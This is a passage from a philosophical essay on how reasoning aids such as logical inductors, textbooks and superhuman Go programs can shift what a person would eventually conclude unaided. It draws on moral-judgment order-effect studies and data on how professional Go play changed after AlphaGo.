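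The price of each statement eventually settles. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, making at least 20 cents each time. Similar arguments show that the price approaches $1 for every provable statement and $0 for every refutable one. In the limit, the prices satisfy all the rules of probability.

A logical inductor can also assign high probabilities to true claims before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers every input. A logical inductor will learn the pattern. For every large enough n, it will by day n give a high probability to the claim that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program on that input would take centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying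 enough of them. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of pi, a logical inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

All logical inductors converge to the same probability for any statement that the theory proves or refutes. A second computer that delivers the same theorems sooner therefore only speeds up the reasoning about these statements, and the limit precisely defines what the reasoner would eventually have reached unaided.

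### Two inductors that never agree

Two logical inductors over the same theory can disagree every day before the limit. *The set of logical inductors is not convex*, a reply to a question by Sam Eisenstat, gives the construction. For each day n, take a sentence stating that its own price in the first market on that day is below 50 cents. Traders would buy the sentence if its price were well below 50 cents, since it would be true, and sell it if the price were well above, since it would be false, so the price approaches 50 cents.

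The second market allows slower traders, which have enough time to recompute the first market's prices. They can tell whether the first price was 49.99 cents or 50.01, and so whether the sentence is true. The second market's prices therefore approach $1 for true sentences and zero for false ones. From some day on, the two markets differ by almost 50 cents on each day's sentence. We can make them differ on the earlier days too, because Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on any finite number of days.

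The average of the two markets is not a logical inductor, because a trader could exploit it. The average price would be close to 75 cents for the true sentences and 25 cents for the false ones, so the trader could buy the first kind and sell the second, making about 25 cents each time.

The two markets eventually agree on each of these sentences, since anyone can settle one by computing the first market's price. For undecidable statements, no proof ever arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that the price of such a statement must settle strictly between zero and $1, but their criterion does not determine where. If a logical inductor includes a trader with a very large budget that buys the statement whenever it costs less than 20 cents and sells whenever it costs more, the price will settle at 20 cents. A similar trader in another inductor can hold the price at 80 cents. If the axioms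 of set theory are consistent, two logical inductors can therefore assign the continuum hypothesis probabilities that differ by 0.6 even after unlimited thought.

An aid that changes the initial mix of traders can therefore change what the reasoner finally believes about undecidable questions, and neither conclusion breaks any rule. The criterion gives even less protection to reasoners with a deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an inductor could set every price to zero on day 23 and still meet it. An adviser could also dictate all the prices for the first million days without violating it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their account as theoretically interesting but impractical, and it offers little guidance for choosing aids over any period within a human lifetime.

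### How fast the work grows

Scott Aaronson argued in "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity" (2013) that accounts of knowledge should consider how much computation an answer takes. He discusses 2^43,112,609 − 1, then the largest known prime. Anyone can describe "the next prime after that one", but nobody would say we know which number it is. Aaronson's explanation is that we have an efficient method for writing out the digits of the first number but not the second.

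Complexity theory measures how the work needed to answer a question grows with the question's length. With known methods, finding the nth digit of pi takes at least about n steps. An ordinary computer can find the 87,653rd digit in well under a second. Writing down the position 10^100 takes only 101 digits, but finding the digit at that position would take about 10^100 steps, far more than any computer anyone could build would ever perform.

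This suggests a baseline between the two collapses, namely whatever the reasoner could work out with effort that grows only moderately as questions get longer. A calculator stays within this baseline, because the work of multiplying on paper grows moderately with the length of the numbers. A machine that solved every SAT problem instantly would go far beyond it, unless SAT has an efficient algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

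I think this is the most promising way to make "eventually" precise, but it applies only to methods, not to single answers. Any one digit of pi could be printed in a table and looked up almost instantly. A growth rate also doesn't distinguish a method that takes an afternoon from one that takes a thousand times as long on every question, although that difference matters in practice.

In *Knowledge on a Budget*, Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) model each piece of evidence as requiring a specified amount of a resource such as time, memory or energy. Their logic separates what someone could observe in principle from what they can observe on a given budget. They deal with observations, but it would be natural to treat computations in the same way. An aid that only reduced the resources required would leave what is knowable in principle unchanged. The person would still have to decide how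 to use the budget, and two people with the same budget and the same resource requirements could reach different conclusions.

### Omniscience as a standard to approximate

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, describes two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his mind, so he is uncertain only about facts such as which game it is. Emmy is part of her world and smaller than it. She can improve herself, but has to worry about whether each change will help. Alexei never faces that problem, so a theory of Alexei may be no help in choosing which aids Emmy should use.

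That conclusion is too strong. Although no aid is any use to Alexei, we can still use his beliefs as the standard for judging Emmy's. A calculator brings her beliefs about sums closer to his, and a misprinted table moves them further away. Without some such standard, it is hard to explain what makes Ferguson's result a correction of Shanks's and not merely a disagreement with it.

Getting closer to the ideal can help even someone who will never reach it. Suppose Emmy gives 30% to rain tomorrow and 50% to no rain, though the two figures should add up to 100%. A common penalty for inaccuracy adds the squares of the errors, which comes to 0.74 if it rains and 0.34 if it doesn't. Changing the figures to 40% and 60% reduces the penalty to 0.72 or 0.32. Moving halfway, to 35% and 55%, reduces it to 0.725 or 0.325. Either change improves her accuracy whether or not it rains, and she can make it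 without knowing anything else that Alexei knows.

Pettigrew adds a reason to regard omniscience as an ideal. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person should never expect free information to make their decision worse. If thinking took no time or effort, a rational person would therefore never have a reason to stop. Pettigrew concludes that omniscience is still required of agents with unlimited computation and storage, but that the rest of us can be criticized only for ignorance that would have been worth the time and effort to remove.

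This is a good defense, but it has limits. Emmy's figures would also add up to 100% if an aid changed them to 30% and 70%, or to 50% and 50%. All these pairs are equally consistent, but they differ by up to 20 percentage points on the chance of rain. Whoever repairs her beliefs can choose among them, just as a SAT solver can choose among satisfying assignments.

No one can build Alexei and ask him, either. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir set out one version of the ideal in 1982, which gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. If a formula did define them, "has probability 1" would pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula can do that. The paper then considers a weaker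 ideal based on what is provable. Formulas can define some probabilities that meet this ideal, but no program can compute probabilities that do. A logical inductor approaches probabilities of this second kind, but no program can determine in general how close it has come.

The most serious difficulty is that an aid can improve some of a person's beliefs and still lead them to a worse decision. The engineer discussed earlier has a shortcut for proving that designs are cheap but none for proving that they are unsafe. Suppose a design is cheap and unsafe, so Alexei would reject it. The engineer initially gives it a 50% chance of being cheap and, independently, a 50% chance of being safe, and will approve it if the chance of both is above 40%. That chance is 25%, so the engineer rejects the design. The shortcut then proves that the design is cheap, which raises the chance of both to 50%, and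 the engineer approves it.

The engineer now agrees with Alexei about the cost but not about the decision. Alexei could not have made this mistake, because he would have known about the danger as soon as he knew the cost. For the same reason, his example does not help the engineer decide whether to investigate the cost or the danger first.

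## A textbook, and what its reader would eventually have worked out

An engineer who cannot consult an omniscient reasoner can still ask where more time would have led. Wei Dai used this idea in the exchange with Paul Christiano about the toaster, when Christiano asked about a textbook on relativity. Dai argued that with enough time, readers would work out the book's contents themselves, and that any remaining difference would be small compared with the noise of deliberation. Dai also claimed that there is fairly strong evidence that a textbook by a human author is unlikely to derail readers permanently.

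Christiano doubted that any such influence is easy to rule out, because new memories change the output of deliberation by default. This concern is stronger for a textbook than for a toaster, since a textbook is meant to create memories. Someone who learned relativity in a semester and someone who worked it out over thirty years would know the same theorems but have very different memories.

Dai's argument is the clearest statement of the same-endpoint test. It assumes that the reader could have worked out what is in the book, that "enough time" specifies a definite endpoint, and that the remaining differences are random.

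### Measurements that thought cannot supply

A relativity textbook contains derivations, which a reader could in principle produce alone, but it also contains measurements. Vladimir Ignatowski showed in 1910 how much can be derived without measurements. Suppose the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and space and time are the same everywhere and in every direction. If a passenger walks forward at speed u on a train moving at speed v, their speed relative to the ground must then be (u + v)/(1 + Kuv), where K is a constant of nature.

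If K is zero, speeds add up, as in Newton's physics. If K is 1/c², where c is the speed of light, the formula is Einstein's. The assumptions allow both values, and further thought does not help to choose between them. Everyday experience doesn't help either, because the two formulas differ by only about 10^-14 meters per second for a passenger walking at 1 meter per second on a train moving at 30.

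A reader also would not have found out by thinking alone, however long they thought, how much the Sun's gravity bends light. Einstein had predicted about 1.75 arcseconds, while Newton's theory suggested half as much. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun to find out which figure was right.

If we let the unaided reader make observations, as we let the traveler without a map walk the streets, the reader would need telescopes, an expedition and colleagues. Even Einstein used other people's measurements and learned the geometry he needed with help from a friend, Marcel Grossmann. "Working it out yourself" would then describe the work of a scientific community, which normally passes on its results in books.

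For the measurements in a textbook, it is more useful to ask whether the author reports them accurately and selects them fairly. If a misprint changed 1.75 to 0.75, the reader could not correct it by thinking harder, but could by checking a second book or taking measurements at another eclipse.

### An endpoint without a signal

For the derivations, "enough time" could mean that the reader keeps thinking and eventually stops changing their mind. U is then whatever they believe from that point on. Putnam (1965) made this idea exact in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*. He imagined a machine that receives a number and prints a series of yeses and noes. It may change its answer any finite number of times, and its last answer must be correct, but there need not be a way to tell which answer is last. Mark Gold published a similar definition in the same journal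 issue. In his version, a procedure makes guesses forever, and it solves a problem if all its guesses from some point on are correct and the same.

Such procedures can do things that ordinary ones cannot. No computer program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A trial-and-error procedure can answer "no", run the program, and change the answer to "yes" if the program stops. Its final answer is always right, and it changes its answer at most once, so a "yes" is final. However, a "no" may still change even after a billion steps.

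A harder question is whether an odd number of the first 1,000 programs on some list will stop. The procedure starts with "no", runs all 1,000 programs side by side, and switches its answer each time one stops. After at most 1,000 switches, it has the right answer and keeps it forever. Putnam proved that trial and error can settle exactly the questions a computer could settle if it could look up whether any given program stops.

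We cannot repair these procedures by adding a reliable signal that they have finished. If the signal always came eventually, and never before the procedure had changed its answer for the last time, a computer could wait for it and then read off the answer. The computer could then determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

A person who has held the same opinion for thirty years is in a similar position to someone looking at a "no" from Putnam's machine, because the answer could still change. Physicists accepted Newton's theory of gravity for more than two centuries before Einstein replaced it in 1915. A physicist in 1850 who wondered where long reflection on gravity would lead had good reason to think it would lead to Newton's theory. Putnam's machine is also certain to settle on the right answer eventually, but real deliberation isn't. For example, a person may go back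 and forth about free will until they die.

Still, a derivation resembles a "yes", because a reader who has followed one knows that an unaided search through all possible derivations would eventually have found it. The book therefore provides evidence about U that the reader could not get by waiting. It provides no such evidence for an author's opinion that relativity shows the passage of time to be an illusion, because readers cannot settle that with a finite check.

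### How a long reflection changes the reader

Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, described a mistake in many definitions that rely on what would happen under certain conditions. Such a definition fails if bringing about those conditions would change the thing being defined. Shope found the mistake in several theories of knowledge, in John Rawls's definition of "good", and in some theories that define what is right by the reactions of an ideal observer.

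In *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, Girard and Moretti recount Mark Johnston's example of a shy chameleon. It is green while it sits in the dark, but it would blush red the instant anyone came close enough to see it. Defining "green" as "would look green to someone who observed it in daylight" wrongly implies that the chameleon is not green.

The problem also affects the view that a statement is true if and only if people would rationally believe it at the end of inquiry, when they had all the evidence. For example, people would believe the statement "inquiry has ended" at the end of inquiry, so on this view it is already true. Girard and Moretti defend the view by arguing that proofs like this one are valid only on controversial metaphysical assumptions. Their defense does not apply to the chameleon example, and the same-endpoint test has the same problem as that example.

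Suppose a student wonders whether they need a physics tutor. If they thought alone until they had worked out relativity, they would no longer need one, so U for this question is "no". A friend who persuades them to hire a tutor therefore moves them as far from U as possible, even though the friend is right. We can avoid this result by asking what the later self would advise the student to do now, as ideal-adviser theories of value do. The later self would remember how hard it was to work out relativity alone and recommend the tutor.

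But thirty years of solitary physics would probably change the adviser too, including how much they care about physics compared with, say, friends or children. The textbook takes a few months to read, so its reader may well remain closer to the person who first asked the question. Christiano's point about new memories therefore also applies to working without the textbook, which creates far more new memories. If A and U differ, the book may have changed the reader less than thirty years without it would have.

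### The same ideas in a different order

An author also chooses the order of ideas, which doesn't change the theorems readers can prove but may affect what they find obvious. In "How to Teach Special Relativity" (1976), the physicist John Bell described two spaceships connected by a fragile thread. They accelerate gently and identically, so an observer who stays at the starting point sees the distance between them remain constant. The thread should contract as its speed increases, but the ships prevent this, so it eventually breaks.

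Bell put the problem to physicists at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and their clear consensus was, wrongly, that the thread would not break. Bell thought courses overemphasized Einstein's break with earlier physics, which had treated contraction as a physical effect on moving objects. Many who answered wrongly at first corrected themselves after working out how things would look from on board. Their training had affected their first answer, but they shared a method for reaching the right one.

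Moral questions have no comparable calculation. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented hypothetical cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the boxcar's path. People tended to rate the two actions as equally good or bad when Push came first, but only about half did when Switch came first. The order of the cases had effects of similar size in all three groups.

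After presenting the cases, the researchers asked the philosophers about the *doctrine of the double effect*, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why pushing is worse than switching. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, but only 46% of those who saw Push first did.

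The researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, where the same conduct happens to turn out well or badly. When both orders encouraged philosophers to judge the cases differently, 70% accepted the doctrine, compared with 28% when both orders encouraged them to judge the cases alike. Among respondents with a doctorate and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

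In 2015 the same researchers published a larger test, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. It had 497 respondents with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, from departments the researchers had not contacted before. Each respondent saw Switch and either Push or Drop, in which a lever drops the victim into the boxcar's path. The table shows the share who rated their two cases equally.

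| Respondents and cases | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The larger shift among ethics specialists could be due to chance, since this comparison included only 99 of them. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no kind of expertise that reduced the effect. It was no smaller among the 40% of philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion on these issues before the experiment.

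Reflection did not reduce the effect of order either. The researchers told half of the respondents to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These respondents spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others, but order affected them just as much.

Most of the shift was in the ratings of Switch. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, while Push only went from 5.5 to 5.2. This fits *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), which argues that order affects judgments only of actions people normally find acceptable, and only immediately after one they find unacceptable.

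The difference between 24% and 45% is large enough to detect with about 80 people in each group, by the statistical standards used earlier for the toaster.

It is less clear that order changes people's final views. Respondents rated the first case before they saw the second, so the two groups had different information at that point. Everyone had seen both cases by the time they answered the question about the doctrine, so their answers to it are a better test of a lasting effect. On that question, the 2012 result did not recur in the larger study, where 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman caution that only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to those of the original study, too few for a proper comparison.

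They did find that the choice of cases affected responses to another principle. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said that harming one person face to face to help several others is morally better than doing so less personally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

Later research has mostly confirmed that expertise gives limited protection. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe a preregistered 2021 study of five ways wording or context can influence a moral judgment. Overall, these influenced both moral philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but not significantly so. Among philosophers alone, only one of the five effects was significant on a strict criterion. The five cases always came in the same order, so the study did not test order effects, which *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*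 (2025) calls well established in the psychology of moral decisions.

The specialists' results are a problem for Dai's argument, because the specialists had already had years to think about these cases and the order of two short descriptions still shifted their answers within minutes. A defender could reply that an answer to an online survey is no guide to what the same person would conclude in a book, and I think that is fair. The studies show that order can affect people's quick judgments even after years of thought, but they leave open whether it would still matter at the end of a long deliberation.

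### "I would have got there on my own"

Readers also have to estimate what they could have done without the book. In *Harder Than You Think*, Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) ran eight experiments with 2,440 participants to study how well people separate their own ability from the help they receive. The tasks tested general knowledge, memory for particular events, and problem-solving. People who receive outside help tend to become overconfident about their own ability. Their self-assessments were more accurate when the help came after a delay or when they had to actively choose it.

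A textbook that gives each solution immediately after the problem provides neither safeguard. The solution looks natural once readers have seen it, so they conclude that they would have found it themselves. None of the experiments involved anything like years of physics, but it would be surprising if people judged their ability to discover relativity more accurately than their ability to solve a small problem.

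The history of the subject suggests that most readers would be wrong to think they would eventually have worked out the textbook's contents. Einstein began trying to extend relativity to gravity in 1907 and needed eight years, with help. Dai was talking to Christiano, who is much better at mathematics than most people but would probably still need more than a lifetime to reproduce a whole textbook alone. If "enough time" is longer than any life, the claim is about an imaginary person, and we have little reason to trust anyone's confidence in it.

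Readers can get better evidence of what they would have worked out themselves by trying each problem before they look at the solution. Someone who solves 30 of 100 problems within a day each, and 45 within a week each, knows they could solve at least those 45 without help. They also learn how quickly extra time stops helping. They still don't know whether they would eventually have solved the other 55, for the same reason that an observer of Putnam's machine doesn't know whether a "no" will last.

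### Comparing spreads and recovering from detours

Dai's argument contains two replies to these objections. The first is to compare spreads of outcomes rather than single outcomes, as with the toaster. This answers Christiano's point about memories as long as the memories' effects are unrelated to the question.

The same reply covers order if different readers meet ideas in different orders. If people without a book were equally likely to encounter Switch or Push first, the figures from 2015 imply that about 34.5% of them would rate the two actions equally. The share would be the same if readers were spread evenly across many textbooks, half beginning with Switch and half with Push. If everyone read a single textbook that began with Switch, the share would fall to 24%, a distance of about 0.1. An influence that varies randomly from author to author can therefore shift readers' conclusions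 systematically when one book dominates the subject.

Comparing spreads also requires data on people without the aid. Such data are rare, although Go players left records of many games from before superhuman programs existed. The data also usually describe groups, whereas U describes imagined reruns of one person's deliberation. If an aid makes every member of an evenly split population change sides, the split stays at 50/50.

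Dai's other reply is that a detour is acceptable if the reader can recover from it. This works well for Bell's spaceships, since physicists who gave the wrong answer could find their mistake by calculation. It also works for a misprinted measurement, which a reader can check against another book. In both cases, the reader can recover without a good estimate of U, and even if U can't be reached within a lifetime.

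But being able to go back does not guarantee the same odds of reaching each conclusion. In an earlier example, b could become a or c, c could become b or d, and nothing changed a or d. Suppose a reasoner at b or c takes each of the two available steps half the time. Starting from b, they end at a two thirds of the time and at d one third of the time. An aid that moves them from b to c raises their chance of ending at d from one third to two thirds, even though their next step may take them back to b.

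So recoverability protects a reader only if something makes them likely to go back and reconsider. In physics, failed predictions and disagreements between books do this. A reader who has adopted a moral principle because of the examples in chapter one may never meet anything that conflicts with it, and may interpret later examples in its light. I think Dai was right to trust the relativity textbook. The best reason is that its readers can check it against calculations, measurements and other books, even though hardly any of them would have written it themselves.

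## Go players before and after superhuman programs

Professional players of the board game Go have kept records of their games for more than four centuries. For almost all of that time, they had no aid that could play as well as they did. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. By about 2018 anyone could download a program stronger than any person. The records therefore let us compare the conclusions a community of experts reached without such an aid with those it reached with one.

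### A fixed value for every position

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who fills the last empty point next to a connected group of enemy stones removes that group. When both players pass, whoever controls more of the board wins. Black moves first, so White receives extra points, called *komi*.

Some versions of the rules of Go forbid repeating an earlier position, so every game under them must end with a definite score. One move before the end, the player can compare the scores that the possible moves lead to and choose the best. That score is the value of the position. Working backward gives every position, including the empty board, a value equal to the final score if neither player makes a mistake from then on.

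In 2002 a program by Erik van der Werf found that Black can win all 25 points on an empty 5 × 5 board by starting in the center. The full board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim 2025) counts 94 quadrillion ways to play the first seven moves alone. No person or program can fully compute the values of positions on the full board, so even the strongest programs only estimate them.

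### Decades without improvement

In a 2023 PNAS study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They measured the quality of each move by using a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice. If the chances are 49% and 52%, the professional has lost three percentage points. The comparison took 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 per move. They measured novelty by finding the point at which each game first departed from every earlier game on record.

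The quality of Go players' moves hardly changed from 1950 until AlphaGo's victory, and then it rose quickly. In *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found a similar rise in 749,190 moves. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players that also summarizes the research on Go, reports that they found a gain of more than half a percentage point within a year after the first free program like AlphaGo came out in February 2017. The gain leveled off at about two points in less than two years. AlphaGo had won eleven months before that release, but players could not use it, so the timing suggests they improved by studying with a program. Another study by Shin and colleagues supports this. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside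 did.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorized the program's moves by separating moves that matched the program's choice from moves that differed. About 40% of the improvement came from matching moves, and the rest came from moves that differed but were still better than before. Novel moves also became more common and more closely linked to high quality. This is good evidence that players did more than copy, but it isn't conclusive, because they could also have memorized the program's second choice or a different program's top choice.

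A Go teacher's essay, *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, raises a stronger objection. It reanalyzed the data and found that all the improvement came before move 60, when players can still rely on memorized sequences. Choi and colleagues also found the largest gains early in the game. A commenter suggested that the opening may be where programs have found the most ideas that people can use. If the essay is right, the programs have given professionals better conclusions about openings without making them better at working out new positions.

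A match in July 2026 provides some evidence for both views. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, faced KataGo, a leading free program, with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. He lost the first game. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that KataGo's second move was so unusual that it made a month of his preparation useless, although he thought it might have been a one-point mistake. In the second game he followed a program-era sequence of more than 50 moves without error. He then started a fight he had planned to avoid and won it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. He won that game and the third.

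### The early corner invasion

Players often begin by placing a stone on a corner's 4-4 point, four lines in from the two nearest edges. An opponent can invade underneath it at the 3-3 point and usually secure a small territory there. In exchange, the first player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. For decades professionals thought the wall was worth more than the corner early in the game, and teachers told students to delay the invasion.

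In early 2017 a new version of AlphaGo invaded corners early in online games against top professionals, who soon began doing the same. Human invaders had usually finished by exchanging moves along the second line, which secured the corner but also repaired weaknesses in the opponent's wall. The programs skipped this exchange, so the wall was worth less than people had assumed. The early invasion is now routine. KataGo played it in the second game against Shin Jin-seo, according to International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

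In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how far players' judgments changed by comparing the first eight moves in a corner across about 52,500 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The most common pattern after February 2017 had almost never appeared before then, but it soon made up 18.7% of the total. The five earlier favorites quickly became obsolete.

### Did players become more alike?

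The four most common corner patterns made up 8–13% of the total in each year before 2017, and as much as 37% afterward. By the measure used for the juror and the toaster, the distribution of corner patterns moved by at least 0.24, since no four patterns had made up more than 13% before. The sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20. The strongest players converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth.

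Over a longer period, the programs' effect looks smaller. Beheim studied the first two moves of 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that their diversity was already at a low point in 2012. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change soon returned to its earlier level. Players had also moved from many small communities into a few large ones, which may explain much of the earlier convergence. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) notes that anyone who attributes convergence to AI has to separate its effect from changes in how players share information. The two sets of results are compatible because the programs mostly changed the moves that came after the first few.

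We would expect some convergence if players were correcting mistakes. But several opening moves may have exactly the same value under perfect play, and if everyone copies the same program, they will still all choose the same one, much as everyone who uses the same SAT solver may get the same solution. In The Dong-Ilbo's *‘신공지능’ 신진서 9단 “두고싶은 수와 AI 수 비교하며 몇년 씨름* (2026), Shin Jin-seo says that in the middle of a game it makes little difference whether a move has a 50% or a 49% chance of winning, and that players' styles still show in their choices. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin's moves match the program's choice a little over 37% of the time.

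### Using a program to grade people

All the measurements of quality depend on a program's estimates of the chance of winning. With a komi of 6.5 points there are no draws, so under perfect play each side's chance of winning from any position is either 0% or 100%. A program's estimate of 52% reflects uncertainty about which it is, much as someone might give a 10% chance that a distant digit of pi is 7. A professional's move that lowers the estimate by three percentage points may therefore not change the result under perfect play.

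The programs also make mistakes. In 2017 the Chinese champion Ke Jie lost all three games to a version of AlphaGo and said that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* notes that a few months later AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat that version 89–11. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacking programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into positions that it badly misjudged, though they were not good at Go in general.

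These faults weaken the evidence for improvement after 2017 more than the evidence that quality was flat before. Professionals now study with programs much like the one that grades them. If those programs overrated the corner invasion, players who copied them would get better scores without playing better. Players in the 1980s had no such programs to copy. Their scores would hide real progress only if the program undervalued their improvements. This could have happened if they got better at creating positions that were hard for human opponents, because the program's estimates are based on much stronger play.

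*Very simple statistical evidence that AlphaGo has exceeded human limits* (2020) compares the distances between successive moves in 73,522 professional games from 1940 to 2017, without using a program's estimates. It finds little change from decade to decade and infers that human skill hardly changed either. But distance is a poor guide to skill, because completely random play also has large distances between moves, as Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues show in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026).

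Cerioli and colleagues also raise a question about when the unaided period ended. They used KataGo to measure how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another in professional games since 1980. This "tension" was fairly stable until it began to rise in 2008, and it peaked between 2016 and 2019. The first increase coincided with an earlier generation of programs, such as Crazy Stone. Professionals probably learned little from these, since Crazy Stone still needed a four-stone handicap to beat one in 2013.

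Match results are better evidence of strength because they don't depend on anyone's estimates. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the commentator Park Jung-sang says that without ten years of learning from AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult for a human player. Researchers can't test this by having the players of 2015 face KataGo. But Beheim notes that perfect endgame play can be calculated exactly, so researchers could check how often each decade's professionals found the best endgame moves.

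### Were players approaching the endpoint?

The rules of Go give each position a correct value, but players won't necessarily settle on it or even get closer to it. The correct value can therefore differ from the unaided endpoint U.

On some questions, professionals were clearly getting closer to the answers programs later gave. Komi became standard in the early 1950s, and its usual size later rose from 4.5 points to 5.5 and then 6.5, because Black kept winning more than half the games. KataGo estimates that fair komi is six or seven points, depending on the scoring rules. Beheim also found that self-taught programs mostly choose the same families of openings that people had settled on during the twentieth century. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that when a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed 300 years of human games, its moves increasingly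 matched the players' moves, even before people could learn from it.

Yet average quality was flat for more than six decades. This may partly reflect changes in the professional game. Far more people play professionally now, so the best players may have improved while the average stayed the same. Players also have less time, so maintaining the same quality would be a kind of progress. One famous game ran from October 1933 to January 1934, whereas a modern game usually takes a few hours.

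Even so, a mistake about the corner invasion could easily last. If both players think an early invasion is bad, neither tries it, and neither loses a game because of the mistake. When someone does try it, the result is little evidence of whether the move is good. Detecting a difference of one percentage point in the chance of winning takes about 39,000 games with each move, as in the toaster example, and Beheim's whole collection has only about three times that many games. Players therefore relied partly on reputation. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticized a popular eighth move in one opening, and professionals stopped playing it even though its win rate was respectable.

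One could reply that professionals had the wrong incentives. They earn their living by beating the next opponent, so they have little reason to spend hundreds of games testing a move that most of their colleagues think is bad. In the early 1930s a few talented young players did experiment widely, and the variety of openings increased greatly, although most of the new ones later disappeared. Professionals paid to test unpopular moves might well have discovered the value of the early invasion without a program.

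Another reply is that 66 years is too short. The version of AlphaGo Zero that won 89–11 had played 29 million games against itself. Professionals played about 70,000 recorded games between 2003 and 2021, and at that rate they would need almost 8,000 years to play as many. People learn far more from each game than a program does, so this is not a forecast, but "eventually" could still mean a very long time. In Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), Shin Jin-seo says people could not beat AI on equal terms even if all of humanity made it their goal.

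With unlimited time, players could calculate every value by hand, so a program that gave them correct values would only speed them up. This follows from the rules of Go alone, and would be just as true of players who never improved. But to claim that a real community would eventually have reached an answer, we need evidence that its mistakes were shrinking, or at least a reason to expect them to shrink. Professionals had such a reason for komi, because every game they played tested it. They had much less reason to expect progress on the early invasion, because their shared opinion of the move kept them from testing it.

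## Patient decision aids, framing and defaults

Many medical decisions have no answer that is correct for every patient, unlike positions in Go, which each have a correct value even if nobody can compute it. A man with early prostate cancer may live about as long with regular monitoring as with surgery, but surgery can cause incontinence, and monitoring means living with an untreated cancer. The better option for him depends on how much he minds each of these drawbacks. Doctors call such decisions *preference-sensitive*.

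*Patient decision aids* are meant to help people make these decisions. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* describes them as pamphlets, videos or web-based tools that state the decision, set out the options with their benefits and harms, and help people think about which features matter most to them. An aid for the man with prostate cancer might show how many of 100 men become incontinent after each option and ask him to rate how much he would mind. *Development of a decision support intervention for family members of adults* adds that these aids are not intended to encourage a particular choice. On this view, a decision is good if it matches the informed patient's values.

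An international group of researchers maintains the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS), a set of quality criteria for the aids. According to *Journey through the Decades*, these criteria include balanced information about the options and an unbiased presentation of outcomes. In a 2013 review for the group, Purva Abhyankar and colleagues defined balance as a complete and unbiased presentation of the relevant options, in content and format, that lets people process the information without bias. Under the IPDAS checklists, designers should show good and bad features in equal detail, and the original 2006 list also called for both survival and death rates.

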